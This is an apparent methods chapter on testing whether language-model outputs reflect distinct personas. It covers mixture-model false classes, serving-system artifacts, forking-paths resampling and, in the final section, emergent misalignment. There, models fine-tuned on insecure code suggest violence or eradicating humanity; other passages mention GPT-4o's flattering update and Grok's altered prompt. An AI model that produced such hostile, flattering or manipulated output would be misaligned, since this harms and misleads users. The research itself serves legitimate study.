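Psychologists returned to the problem in 2003, when growth mixture modeling had become popular. This method sorts people into latent classes by how a measure changes over time. It can, for example, separate children whose antisocial behaviour grows from those whose behaviour improves, or conversations that turn hostile from those that stay friendly. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran tried it on a simulated population with only one group. Each person was measured five times. The average started at 1.00 and rose by 0.80 between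 measurements, and people varied smoothly around it in starting level and rate of change.

Bauer and Curran compared normal scores with two kinds of non-normal ones. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are, and both are zero for a normal curve. One non-normal condition had a skew and kurtosis of 1, and the other had a skew of 1.5 and a kurtosis of 6. These values are ordinary for psychological data, and the lognormal word counts have similar ones, 1.75 and 5.9. In samples of 200 or 600 people, the usual criteria mostly selected a single class when scores were normal, but selected two classes in almost every sample when they were not. Splitting the group also distorted its relationships with other variables, which could hide real predictors and produce false ones.

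Bengt Muthén, who had helped develop the method, replied that researchers should not rely on fit alone. In a 2009 post in *Normality assumption in mixed models*, a discussion that victor china (2007) had started on the forum for the Mplus program, he accepted that BIC can favor several meaningless classes. But he thought the warning "overstated", because it might push researchers toward single-class models that distort the results. Real classes can also cause skew. If some pupils are engaged with school from the start and the rest are not, their combined scores will be lopsided. He also advised against transforming scores to remove the skew, since that could erase the evidence of the classes.

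Muthén thinks researchers have to use theory and outside evidence to judge whether a statistical class is a real group. For example, education researchers had described pupils who disengage from school and later drop out. A class of pupils with poor progress in mathematics had a much higher dropout rate, which supported the class because dropout had played no part in the mathematics scores. In trials of antidepressants, he similarly trusted a class of placebo responders because its curve had the shape that theory predicted.

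Bauer and Curran argued that the problem matters in a rejoinder whose title asked whether it was "much ado about nothing". When one skewed group and two normal groups both fit the same data, better tests of fit cannot show which description is right, and the difference matters to anyone who treats the classes as kinds of people.

Later outcomes are useful evidence, but a false class can predict them too. Suppose hostility varies continuously between conversations, and users complain about 10% of conversations with average hostility, plus 4 percentage points for each standard deviation above it. An analyst who labels the most hostile 28% a "hostile class" will find complaint rates of 14.8% in that class and 8.1% in the rest, even though complaints depend only on the level of hostility. A stronger test compares conversations with nearly equal hostility scores on either side of the boundary.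 If the classes are real and affect complaints in some way that the score misses, the complaint rates should still differ there.

Some researchers who use classes don't intend them to represent real groups. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) describes a related method in which a few classes approximate a continuous distribution, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a curve. Daniel Nagin, who developed the method, wrote with Richard Tremblay that the assumption of distinct groups "is unlikely to be strictly correct". In earlier simulations, three to six classes were enough to recover the mean and variance of a continuous trait.

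Sterba and colleagues show that the classes can look very different even when the people differ only by degree. The classes' curves lie one above another if people vary only in their level, but can cross if people also vary in their rate of change. Conversations that differ by degree in how hostile they begin and how quickly they change could therefore produce one class that starts friendly and turns hostile, and another that starts hostile and calms down.

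### Components that allow for skew

One repair is to let each component be skewed, as Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov did in 2015. They used the skew-t distribution, which has adjustable skewness and tails and includes the normal distribution as a special case. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Extending Growth Mixture Models Using Continuous Non-Elliptical Distributions*, cite their example of body-mass index, which is so skewed that a single normal class cannot describe how it develops with age. Anyone who read the extra normal classes needed to fit the skew as kinds of people would count too many. Wei and colleagues extended the method to an even more flexible family of distributions.

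Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, tested the fix on Bauer and Curran's one-group population. They generated 500 samples for each combination of four sample sizes and three shapes. The table shows how often BIC wrongly chose two classes when the components were normal.

| Sample size | Normal scores | Skew 1, kurtosis 2 | Skew 1.6, kurtosis 4 |
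|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

The bootstrap test did no better in large samples. With 3,200 people, it wrongly found a second class in 3% of samples when the scores were normal, but in 94% and 100% of samples under the two skewed conditions. With skew-t components, BIC never chose two classes, whatever the sample size or the shape of the scores.

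The error rates at 200 and 800 people are lower than Bauer and Curran's results would suggest. The average BIC values imply that the second class added only three parameters, so it may have been less able to fit a long tail.

An analyst who adds skew-t components to the list of candidates and then picks the lowest BIC can still find false groups. In the skewed samples of 3,200, a model with two classes of symmetric, heavy-tailed curves had the lowest average BIC, 26 points below the single skew-t class in one condition and 18 in the other. The simulated scores were skewed but not exactly skew-t, and with so much data a second class of the wrong shape could fit them slightly better.

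Skewed components also take longer to fit and fail more often. In the largest samples, fitting two skew-t classes to 500 data sets took five to eleven hours, compared with one to four and a half for normal classes. The program found a solution for 81% to 98% of data sets, depending on the condition, compared with at least 94% for normal components. Hohmann, Holtmann and Eid (2018), in *Skew t Mixture Latent State-Trait Analysis*, judged a related model acceptable with large samples, but no version of it gave unbiased estimates, and the skew parameters were among the worst estimated.

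A more serious problem for research on personas is that a skewed component may absorb a rare hostile character into its tail. Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated only single groups, so their perfect record with BIC doesn't show how often skew-t components miss a second group.

Mixture models often miss real groups even when the scores within each group are normally distributed. Shader and Beauchaine (2021), in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling*, ran 1,000 simulations for each of 1,955 combinations of conditions. Growth mixture modeling often split a single skewed group into several. When there were two groups, it performed well only if one of them changed steeply over time, and it often found too few groups under less favorable conditions.

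### How a bounded score makes two peaks

A skewed curve usually has one peak, but the S-shaped formula behind Carson and Reisizadeh's scores can turn one peak into two if the trait varies enough. Suppose a trait $t$ follows a normal curve with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and a judge's score, as a fraction of 100, is $y = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The density of the scores is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-t^2/2s^2} \cdot \frac{1}{y(1-y)}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

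The last factor is large near 0 and 1, where the formula squeezes a wide range of $t$ into a narrow range of scores. The slope of $\ln f$ with respect to $t$ is $\tanh(t/2) - t/s^2$, so every peak or valley satisfies

$$\tanh(t/2) = t/s^2.$$

The equation always has a solution at $t = 0$, the middle of the scale. The left side has a slope of ½ there and flattens on either side, so the straight line on the right can meet it again only if the line's slope, $1/s^2$, is less than ½. The chart therefore has one peak when the variance is 2 or less, and two peaks with a valley in the middle when it is greater.

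| Variance of the trait | Peaks at a score of | Below 20 | From 40 to 60 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8% | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 50 | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| 3 | 7 and 93 | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| 4 | 2 and 98 | 24% | 16% | 24% |

With a variance of 4, the curve is nearly twice as high at its peaks as in the middle, even though average levels of the trait are the most common.

Most assistants behave well most of the time, so a mean above zero is more realistic. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the median score is 95, there is a single peak close to 100, and 2.7% of replies score below 30. Those replies would count as misaligned under Domingues and colleagues' behaviour cut-off if they were coherent, even though they are the lower tail of the same curve.

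If plotting $\ln(y/(1-y))$ instead of $y$ removes the valley, the valley depended on the scale. This doesn't prove there is only one group, because the new scale may not be the right one either. An empty range of scores is better evidence of separate groups than a shallow valley, because no continuous rescaling that keeps the scores in order can create or fill such a gap. For example, if no replies score between 30 and 60, that gap will remain on any such scale.

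### Other sources of false groups in model output

Judges also overuse certain scores. Suppose true scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, but the judge gives exactly 50 to an extra one in ten replies. If the fitting program allows components as narrow as 0.1 points, adding a second component at 50 raises the log-likelihood by about 0.18 per score, more than a second component did for the lognormal word counts. To check for this, the analyst can have the judge score the same replies again on a scale from 1 to 7, or with the direction of the scale reversed. A group that reflects the replies should keep the same members after rescoring, whereas one created by an overused score will break up.

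The judge's instructions can also create false groups. Beauchaine and Waters showed in 2003 that changing what human raters expected could make ratings of a continuous trait look as if they came from distinct classes. A prompt that asks a judge model to look for "the hostile persona" might have the same effect. The remedy is to use a second judge whose instructions describe degrees of hostility and never mention characters.

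Refusals are a particular problem for text embeddings because post-trained models often decline requests in almost the same words. Refusals therefore form a tight cluster, while full answers spread out. This cluster may reflect only a stock phrase, so the analyst should set the refusals aside and look for groups in the remaining answers. The analyst can then use separate branches from the same opening to check whether a high refusal rate goes with a different tone on unrelated questions.

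Length can produce false groups through the lognormal tail or through a limit on reply length. If the chatbot with a median of 200 words had to stop at 300, about 21% of its replies would end there, and the chart would gain a tall second peak at exactly 300. Judges may also score a reply that breaks off mid-sentence differently from a complete one. The researcher can raise the limit until almost no reply reaches it, then check whether any remaining groups also appear among replies of similar length.

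**Pooling prompts or languages** can make separate measures correlate as if they had a common cause, which is more misleading than a false peak on one measure. Suppose a researcher scores politeness and honesty in equal numbers of English and Korean replies. Both scores average 80 in English and 60 in Korean, with a standard deviation of 8 in each language, and the two scores are unrelated within each language. The averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart, so each pooled chart has two peaks. By the two-class formula, the pooled scores have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 × 20 = 100, which gives a correlation of 0.61. The judge might simply be harsher in Korean, but the pooled scores look as if a polite, honest persona alternates with a rude, dishonest one. Analyzing each prompt and language separately would show one group each time and no correlation.

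Correlated samples are easy to overlook in a design with branches. If a researcher takes 20 branches from each of 50 openings, there are 1,000 replies, but replies from the same opening resemble each other. With $m$ replies per opening and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, an average of $n$ replies is only as precise as one from

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. With the correlation of 0.42 from the earlier example of personas A and B, 1,000 replies are worth about 111. A criterion that treats them as 1,000 independent observations will accept components too easily. One opening that happens to contain a sarcastic remark can add 20 sarcastic replies to the data, enough for a small bump.

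To test for this, the analyst can resample whole openings with replacement, keeping each opening's branches together, and repeat the analysis. Each opening is missing from about 36% of the resamples. A group that depends on that opening will vanish from those resamples, while one that appears across many openings will usually remain.

### Groups created by the serving system

The software behind a commercial chatbot selects which model answers and what text goes before the user's question. If either varies, the replies can fall into groups that remain whichever judge or scale is used to score them. These groups are real, but they come from that variation and aren't behavioural modes of a single model.

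Routing is the clearest example of how a serving system can create false groups. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent some messages to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Responses under the same product name therefore came from at least two models with different response patterns.

A routing fault can also look like a persistent behavioural mode. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% during the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. To that user, Claude would have seemed to enter a worse state and stay in it.

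Conversations recorded under one model name can differ by date because the model was updated. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw the update three days later. A researcher who pooled that month's conversations under the name GPT-4o could have found a flattering group and a more restrained one.

Hidden instructions in a system prompt can change a model's replies across many topics. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company said someone had altered its prompt without authorization. As with the secret pirate instruction, the changed replies had a common cause in the prefix.

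Memory features have a similar effect. Some services save facts from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones. The model then receives different prefixes when two people type the same question, or when one person asks it before and after a conversation that changes the saved facts.

The surest protection is for researchers to run a model with public weights on their own computer, where they control the weights and every token of the prefix. On a commercial service, they can request a dated version of the model through the API, turn memory off, and record the time, account and model identifier of every call.

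Comparing the probabilities of the first token across calls is a sharper test. A single model with a fixed prefix has only one distribution for the first token, apart from rounding errors, because no token has been sampled yet. If a service reports a probability of 0.62 for "Sure" in most calls but 0.31 in the others, different models, settings or prefixes must have produced the two sets of replies. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by requesting one token many times in each hour and from each account.

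The order of the replies can also suggest whether the system changed during sampling. Separate calls to one fixed model are independent, so hostile replies should be scattered at random through the record. If 50 of 1,000 calls produce hostile replies, one should directly follow another only two or three times on average. Twenty such pairs would suggest that something changed between calls, such as the server. Researchers comparing several prompts should alternate them throughout the experiment. Otherwise, an update halfway through could look like an effect of the prompt.

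### Simulating a world with one group

Even with the serving system under control, a researcher needs to know how often a model with no behavioural modes would produce groups as clear as the observed ones. No general formula covers judges with favorite numbers, limits on length and uneven prompts, but a simulation can include them all. Guerra-Peña and colleagues' experiment provides a template, with the researcher's own data in place of the artificial growth curves. A careful study would take these steps:

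1. Fix the measure of grouping in advance, for example how far the BIC of the best two-group model is below that of the best one-group model.
2. Fit the best one-group model, with a single continuous trait that may be skewed, an average for each prompt, and variation between openings.
3. Draw a data set from it with the same numbers of prompts, openings and branches as the real one.
4. Convert the simulated trait levels to scores with the same bounds, rounding, judge errors and exclusions.
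5. Apply the whole analysis to those scores, repeat with several hundred new data sets, and count how many show groups at least as clear as the real ones.

The second step distinguishes this procedure from the usual bootstrap test, in which the single class generally follows a normal curve. That assumption caused most of the usual test's errors with skewed scores. The trait's distribution still needs a restriction, such as having a single peak before the conversion to scores. It is also wise to try several skewed shapes and report the one that produces groups most often.

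The fourth step is the hardest, because a statistical model produces numbers and the judge scores text. The researcher can estimate the judge's errors by having it score the same replies several times. A more direct method is to write or generate replies whose hostility increases in many small steps, confirm the order with human readers, and give them to the judge in the proportions that the one-group model predicts. If the judge's scores bunch at the two ends, the groups come from the judge's scoring.

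With word counts for 200 replies from the single lognormal group, two normal curves beat one by about 42 BIC points on average, although a common rule of thumb treats a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence. An observed difference of 45 would therefore be unremarkable. If 60 of 500 data sets simulated from a one-group model have a difference at least as large as the real one, the estimated false-alarm rate is 12%. If none do, the true rate for that model is probably below 0.6%.

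The same program can estimate how often the analysis would miss a real behavioural mode. The researcher makes about 5% of the simulated scores resemble those the model gets when told to play a hostile character, then counts how often the analysis detects this hostile group. If it does so in only a fifth of the runs, finding no groups in the real data is weak evidence that there are none.

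## Resampling from the middle of a response

The simulations and statistical tests so far use finished replies. With a language model, a researcher can also stop a reply halfway, save the text, and have the model write the rest a hundred times. If the endings all express the same persona, something in the first half had already determined it, whereas if they express different personas, it was not yet determined. This reasoning assumes that the saved text is a complete record of the model's state, and whether that is true depends on where a model could store a persona.

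### Where a model could keep a persona

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the places where a chat assistant could keep a secret number during a guessing game. A persona could be kept in the same places. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The transcript can hold anything, but only in written words. The model also caches intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, but these results are a fixed function of the weights and the tokens so far. Randomness enters only when the program picks a token, and that token then appears in the text.

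If the weights and the prefix are fixed, the next-token distribution is fixed too. A model therefore cannot pick a hostile persona at random before the first word and store it apart from the text. If 5% of the conversations from one prompt turn hostile, all the conversations still began in the same state and diverged only when the program randomly sampled different tokens.

Rounding errors are a small exception. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most likely token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of one model's solutions to math problems diverged at some point when it ran in a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did in a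 32-bit format. As with the Feynman texts, a single changed token is enough to change the text that follows. These rounding errors can't store a character. A researcher who suspects they are affecting the results can repeat the sampling in 32-bit arithmetic and check whether the same groups of replies appear.

Hidden text is a more important exception. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is part of the prefix even though the user never sees it. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that some services discard it after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. If a model wrote "stay cold with this user" in reasoning that is kept for later turns, it would have a stored persona of a kind. A researcher who resamples a reply therefore has to restore the hidden text along with the visible text.

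### Games with a secret

Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which regenerating the model's final reply may change the object it names. Researchers have since used such games for measurement.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations with the same scripted opening, they then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model fixes a number before it reads the question and answers honestly, then

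$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"is it } i\text{?"}) = 1,$$

because whatever the number is, exactly one of the ten questions has "yes" as its true answer. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, since they almost always answered "no". A few came close to 1, but that doesn't show they had a number in mind. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

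In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) saved the dialogue after a few turns of Hangman and continued it in several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model with a fixed word should confirm that word and reject the other candidates. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, whereas models with private notes that they could reread were much more consistent. Baldelli and colleagues also proved that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't both leave the secret open and guarantee answers that fit one fixed secret.

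Kocakir and Ugurdag studied a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number and tells the player how many digits of each guess are right. They simulated two hosts. One fixes a number at the start. Before each answer, the other picks a number at random from those that fit all its earlier answers, then answers as if that were the secret. In 300 simulated games with each host, players needed 5.92 guesses on average. The two hosts produce exactly the same distribution of games, so, as with the urn, no number of transcripts can tell them apart. Resampling can distinguish them, because if asked for the number in several branches started halfway through a game, the first host would always give the same one, while the second would usually give different ones.

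A persona is easier to sustain than a secret number, because the host isn't allowed to write the number down, while a persona shows in nearly every sentence. Each hostile sentence in the prefix also makes the next one more likely. The failures at Hangman therefore show only that whatever sustains a persona must come from the text, not that a model can't keep one up.

### Plans and stored activations

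The text can determine states inside the model that a reader wouldn't guess from it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave Claude the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude's answer was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found that an internal feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the second line began. The activations at the line break stayed in the cache, and the model used them as it wrote each word.

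Such a plan carries information forward, but it doesn't vary independently of the text. If a server deletes the cache and the same model processes the same text again, it computes nearly the same activations, including the plan. An experimenter can therefore restart the same model from saved text and lose almost nothing. A different model that took over after "His hunger" might settle on another rhyme.

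Beckmann and Butlin tested whether stored activations also carry a persona. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually come to speak as a conscious being. Without changing the text, they then edited the cached activations at the tokens the model had written, shifting those in layers 32 to 47 by about 15% along the direction that separates the usual Assistant from other characters. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. Every reply from the unedited model described it as a "ghost in the machine", and every reply from the edited model described it as a "language model". They then asked 12 other questions, ten times each. A judge model scored the replies from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the other character), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

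Since the words were identical in both conditions, the model must have taken its persona at least partly from the stored activations rather than from the transcript alone. In a companion experiment, the model's position along the same direction during the user's turns was nearly the same whether or not the researchers had held its own replies close to the Assistant. This suggests that the persona carries over from the activations stored for the model's earlier words, rather than persisting through the user's turns.

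These results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. They also don't show that the model stores a persona apart from the text. Without an edit, the words determine the activations, so the edit produced a combination of the two that the model wouldn't have reached by itself. The averages don't show whether the edited replies were all slightly unlike the Assistant or were a mixture of two kinds.

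### Branching at every token

If all conversations from one prefix begin in the same state and end differently, a researcher can look for the tokens at which they part. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a method for this, called forking-paths analysis. It has six steps:

1. Generate one complete reply, the base path, by always taking the most likely token.
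2. At each position, list every token that had a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each of those tokens, keep the text before it, add the token, and sample a batch of continuations. The 2024 study used 30.
4. Reduce each continuation to an outcome, such as the final answer to a question.
5. Combine the outcomes into one distribution for each position.
6. Look for positions where this distribution changes abruptly.

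If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of outcomes after token $w$ at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position, the fifth step is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}.$$

In the sixth step, the researchers measured how far each $o_t$ was from the distribution at the start of the reply, which gave one curve per reply. They then fitted a change-point model, which divides the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each and estimates where the breaks are. They counted a reply as having a break if the model with at least one break was more than nine times as probable as the model with none.

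Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, now an old model, on about 30 prompts from each of seven tasks. The share of replies with a break ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names. In one reply, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Analyzing each reply took about a million tokens.

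Most of the computation in resampling goes to reducing sampling noise. With 20 continuations from a position, an estimated share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so estimates at neighboring positions can easily differ by 15 points even when the true share is the same.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how the curves change as sampling noise is reduced. They used two models with eight billion parameters each and 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely token, and 1,000 in a closer study of two questions. As the number of continuations grew, the curves became smooth almost everywhere. They were flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with sharp changes in between, sometimes at a single token. The remaining jitter shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected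 if it is only sampling noise.

They used this pattern to reduce the number of samples the method needs. Their program first finds the likely break points, then pools counts from neighboring positions within each segment between them, giving closer positions more weight. With five continuations per branch at every token, pooling helps as much as taking about 22 times as many samples. With 30, it helps as much as taking about seven times as many. If the program samples only every fourth token, these figures fall to 5.0 and 3.3 times, respectively.

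Sampling at wider intervals saves tokens but can miss a fork. With 30 continuations, the error near forks more than doubled when the interval grew from four tokens to 16. Pooling also stopped helping at the largest forks, where the raw counts were slightly more accurate. A switch of persona would presumably be a large fork, so the suspected position is worth resampling heavily and measuring with raw counts. These results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly short replies, and may not apply to open conversation.

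A search for a rare persona also needs a different base path. A generally friendly model's most likely reply is friendly, and the method ignores tokens with a probability below 5%, which may be the ones that lead to hostility. It is better to start from a reply that did turn hostile, sample freely from each point along it, and see where the share of hostile endings rises. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes this procedure for a joke request that led to a toxic reply. The toxicity score starts near 0 and ends near 1, and the point where it jumps is the fork.

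If a researcher samples many replies, cuts each at the 200th token and has the model finish them under the same settings, the new replies as a group must have the same distribution as the old ones. The probability of a reply is the probability of its first part times the probability of the rest given that part, and resampling changes neither. Researchers can use this fact to check any resampling experiment. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell substantially when the researchers resampled its answers from the 25th token, and sharply when they did so from the 200th. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had committed to a line of reasoning. But commitment alone can't lower average accuracy, so something else must have differed between the two sets of answers, such as the sampling settings or the choice of answers to resample.

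### How long two modes take to separate

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) develop a theory of how quickly an outcome becomes fixed. Their example is a model that writes stories about cats or dogs. If someone deletes the last few words of a cat story and the model writes them again, the story will still be about a cat. If the cut comes before the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog. They call the stretch of text in which this changes a critical window. Cat stories and dog stories are almost indistinguishable before this window and hardly overlap after it.

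The theory treats the model's output as a mixture but needs no assumption about the shape of the components. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a random walk that represents solving a math problem. Each step goes up or down by one, and the probability of going up is $0.5 + d$ in a strong mode and $0.5 - d$ in a weak mode. Reaching a certain height above the start counts as solving the problem, and reaching the same distance below it counts as getting the problem wrong. They show that the critical window's width is of order $1/d^2$, however long the walk is.

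Take $d = 0.1$, so that the two modes step up with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose both modes are equally likely at the start. Each step up multiplies the odds in favor of the strong mode by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each step down divides them by 1.5. If the walk really is in the strong mode, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

$$(0.6 - 0.4) \times \ln 1.5 \approx 0.081$$

per step. Odds of 19 to 1, which correspond to a probability of 95%, require a logarithm of $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The average reaches that after $2.94/0.081 \approx 36$ steps.

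| $d$ | Probability of a step up in each mode | Steps to average odds of 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 9 |

Halving $d$ makes the window about four times as long. A rare mode also takes longer to emerge. If the strong mode starts with a probability of 5%, its odds are 1 to 19, and reaching 19 to 1 takes about 73 steps with $d = 0.1$.

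A language model has no hidden draw at the start, but a program can produce exactly the same walks as in the example without one. At each step, it works out the probability $q$ of the strong mode from the steps so far and then steps up with probability $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$. The probability of stepping up is 0.50 on the first step. If that step goes up, $q$ rises to 0.6 and the next probability is 0.52. Once $q$ reaches 0.95, the probability of stepping up is 0.59. Early steps that go up by chance gradually push the walk into the strong mode, as the red balls do in the urn, and the mode isn't settled until enough of them have accumulated. A language model that has learned from two kinds of text can behave in this way, with the words already written as its only record of the mode.

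The absence of a sudden jump is weak evidence against behavioural modes. If two personas differ slightly in every sentence, they would separate over dozens or hundreds of tokens, and forking-paths analysis would show a gradual change. Personas would separate at a single token if their first words differed, such as when one opens with a greeting and the other with an insult.

### What a sharp change shows

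Once the researcher has chosen a yes-or-no outcome, every reply ends up committed to one side, whatever produced it. Let $q_t$ now be the probability that a reply will count as hostile, given its first $t$ tokens. This must equal the average of the probabilities that could follow the next token:

$$q_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\le t})\, q_{t+1}(w).$$

When the reply is complete, the probability $q$ is 0 or 1. The squared changes in $q$ along a randomly sampled reply therefore add up to $q_0(1-q_0)$ on average. For a model that is hostile in 5% of replies, this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, whether it has two personas or one continuous trait. The explanations can differ only in how the changes are spread over the tokens. They might come as one large jump or as many small steps.

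A sharp jump supports the claim that the reply became committed to one of a few outcomes at that point, but it doesn't show what kind of outcome it was. When GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", it committed to a name, not a character. In one of its math solutions, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* uses the same procedure to find where a reply turns toxic and where a model commits to a multiple-choice answer. Li and colleagues found critical windows in three models on seven sets of math and reasoning problems, often where the models made important mistakes. Their theory allows right and wrong answers to be treated as two components, so a window between components need not separate two personas.

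The scoring can also exaggerate a jump. Suppose that at one point in a reply the possible endings have judge scores with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5, and that a mildly sarcastic word lowers the mean to 25. If scores below 30 count as misaligned, the share of misaligned endings rises from 16% to 84%, even though the mean has fallen by only ten points on a 100-point scale and the endings are moderately bad with or without the word. To avoid this, researchers can keep the full distribution of scores at each position and check whether it shifts as a whole or whether probability moves from one separate group of scores to another.

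An early fork is evidence for a persona only if it shifts the answers to many unrelated questions. Suppose 6% of replies that begin "Thanks" end in hostility, compared with 70% of those that begin "Honestly". The researcher saves an opening sentence of each kind, ends the model's turn there, and asks 20 unrelated questions in separate branches, as in the earlier design. If the fork determined which character is speaking, the answers should shift together. They should hardly change if it only determined the response to the first request. With 100 branches for each question and opening, the test takes 4,000 replies. At 50 tokens each, they total 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what the original analysis used for one reply. The forking studies from 2024 and 2026 recorded only one outcome per continuation, so they couldn't run this test.

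A broad shift could still come from a continuous trait, because a rude opening can make everything after it somewhat ruder. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with many openings that the model itself sometimes produces, ranging from warm to openly insulting. If the rate of hostile answers rises steadily with the harshness of the opening, the opening changed a trait by degree. If the model has two behavioural modes, few openings should produce intermediate rates. When the model writes a few more sentences after one of these openings before the questions begin, the rate should move toward that of one mode or the other.

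## Emergent misalignment: do the outputs show a second character

Emergent misalignment is the most closely studied case in which a single model seems to produce two characters. After fine-tuning (extra training) on a narrow bad task, a model may still give mostly ordinary assistant answers, but some sound like a film villain's. It can give both kinds of answer to the same question.

### The original experiment

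Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Betley's team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Domingues and colleagues report that some answers suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and others called for eradicating humanity.

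How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. These are averages, so at least one of the eight questions had a rate of 20% or more.

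The most informative control changed only the apparent purpose of the code. When Betley's team fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. If training on flawed code were enough to cause broad misalignment, both versions should have produced it. Supporters of the persona account conclude that the model learns what sort of character would give such answers, and that a security teacher is a different character from a saboteur.

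Later experiments make this control look less decisive. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both datasets and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned copy. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on aesthetic and scatological preferences, close to the 4.0% another team found for insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more. A rate of a few percent is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to be malicious.

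### What two personas would imply

Suppose the fine-tuned model has an ordinary persona that never gives misaligned answers and a hostile one that appears in a share $w$ of conversations. If the hostile persona gives a misaligned answer to question $q$ with probability $b_q$, the overall rate on that question is

$$r_q = w\,b_q.$$

Because $b_q$ cannot exceed 1, $w$ must be at least as large as the highest rate of misaligned answers on any question, which is 20% for Betley's GPT-4o. If $w$ is at least 20%, the 6% average on the longer list means that the hostile persona misbehaves in at most 0.06/0.20 = 30% of its answers there. Wang and colleagues cite 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the hostile persona would have to be present in at least 40% of those models' conversations.

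The hostile persona would also have to be harmful on only some questions. Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores that range from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. If the persona appears equally often on every question, its answers to those that average 99 must be almost perfectly harmless. The average of 73 could mean that 29% of answers score 10 and the rest score 99, or that every answer scores about 73. The standard deviation would be about 40 in the first case and close to zero in the second.

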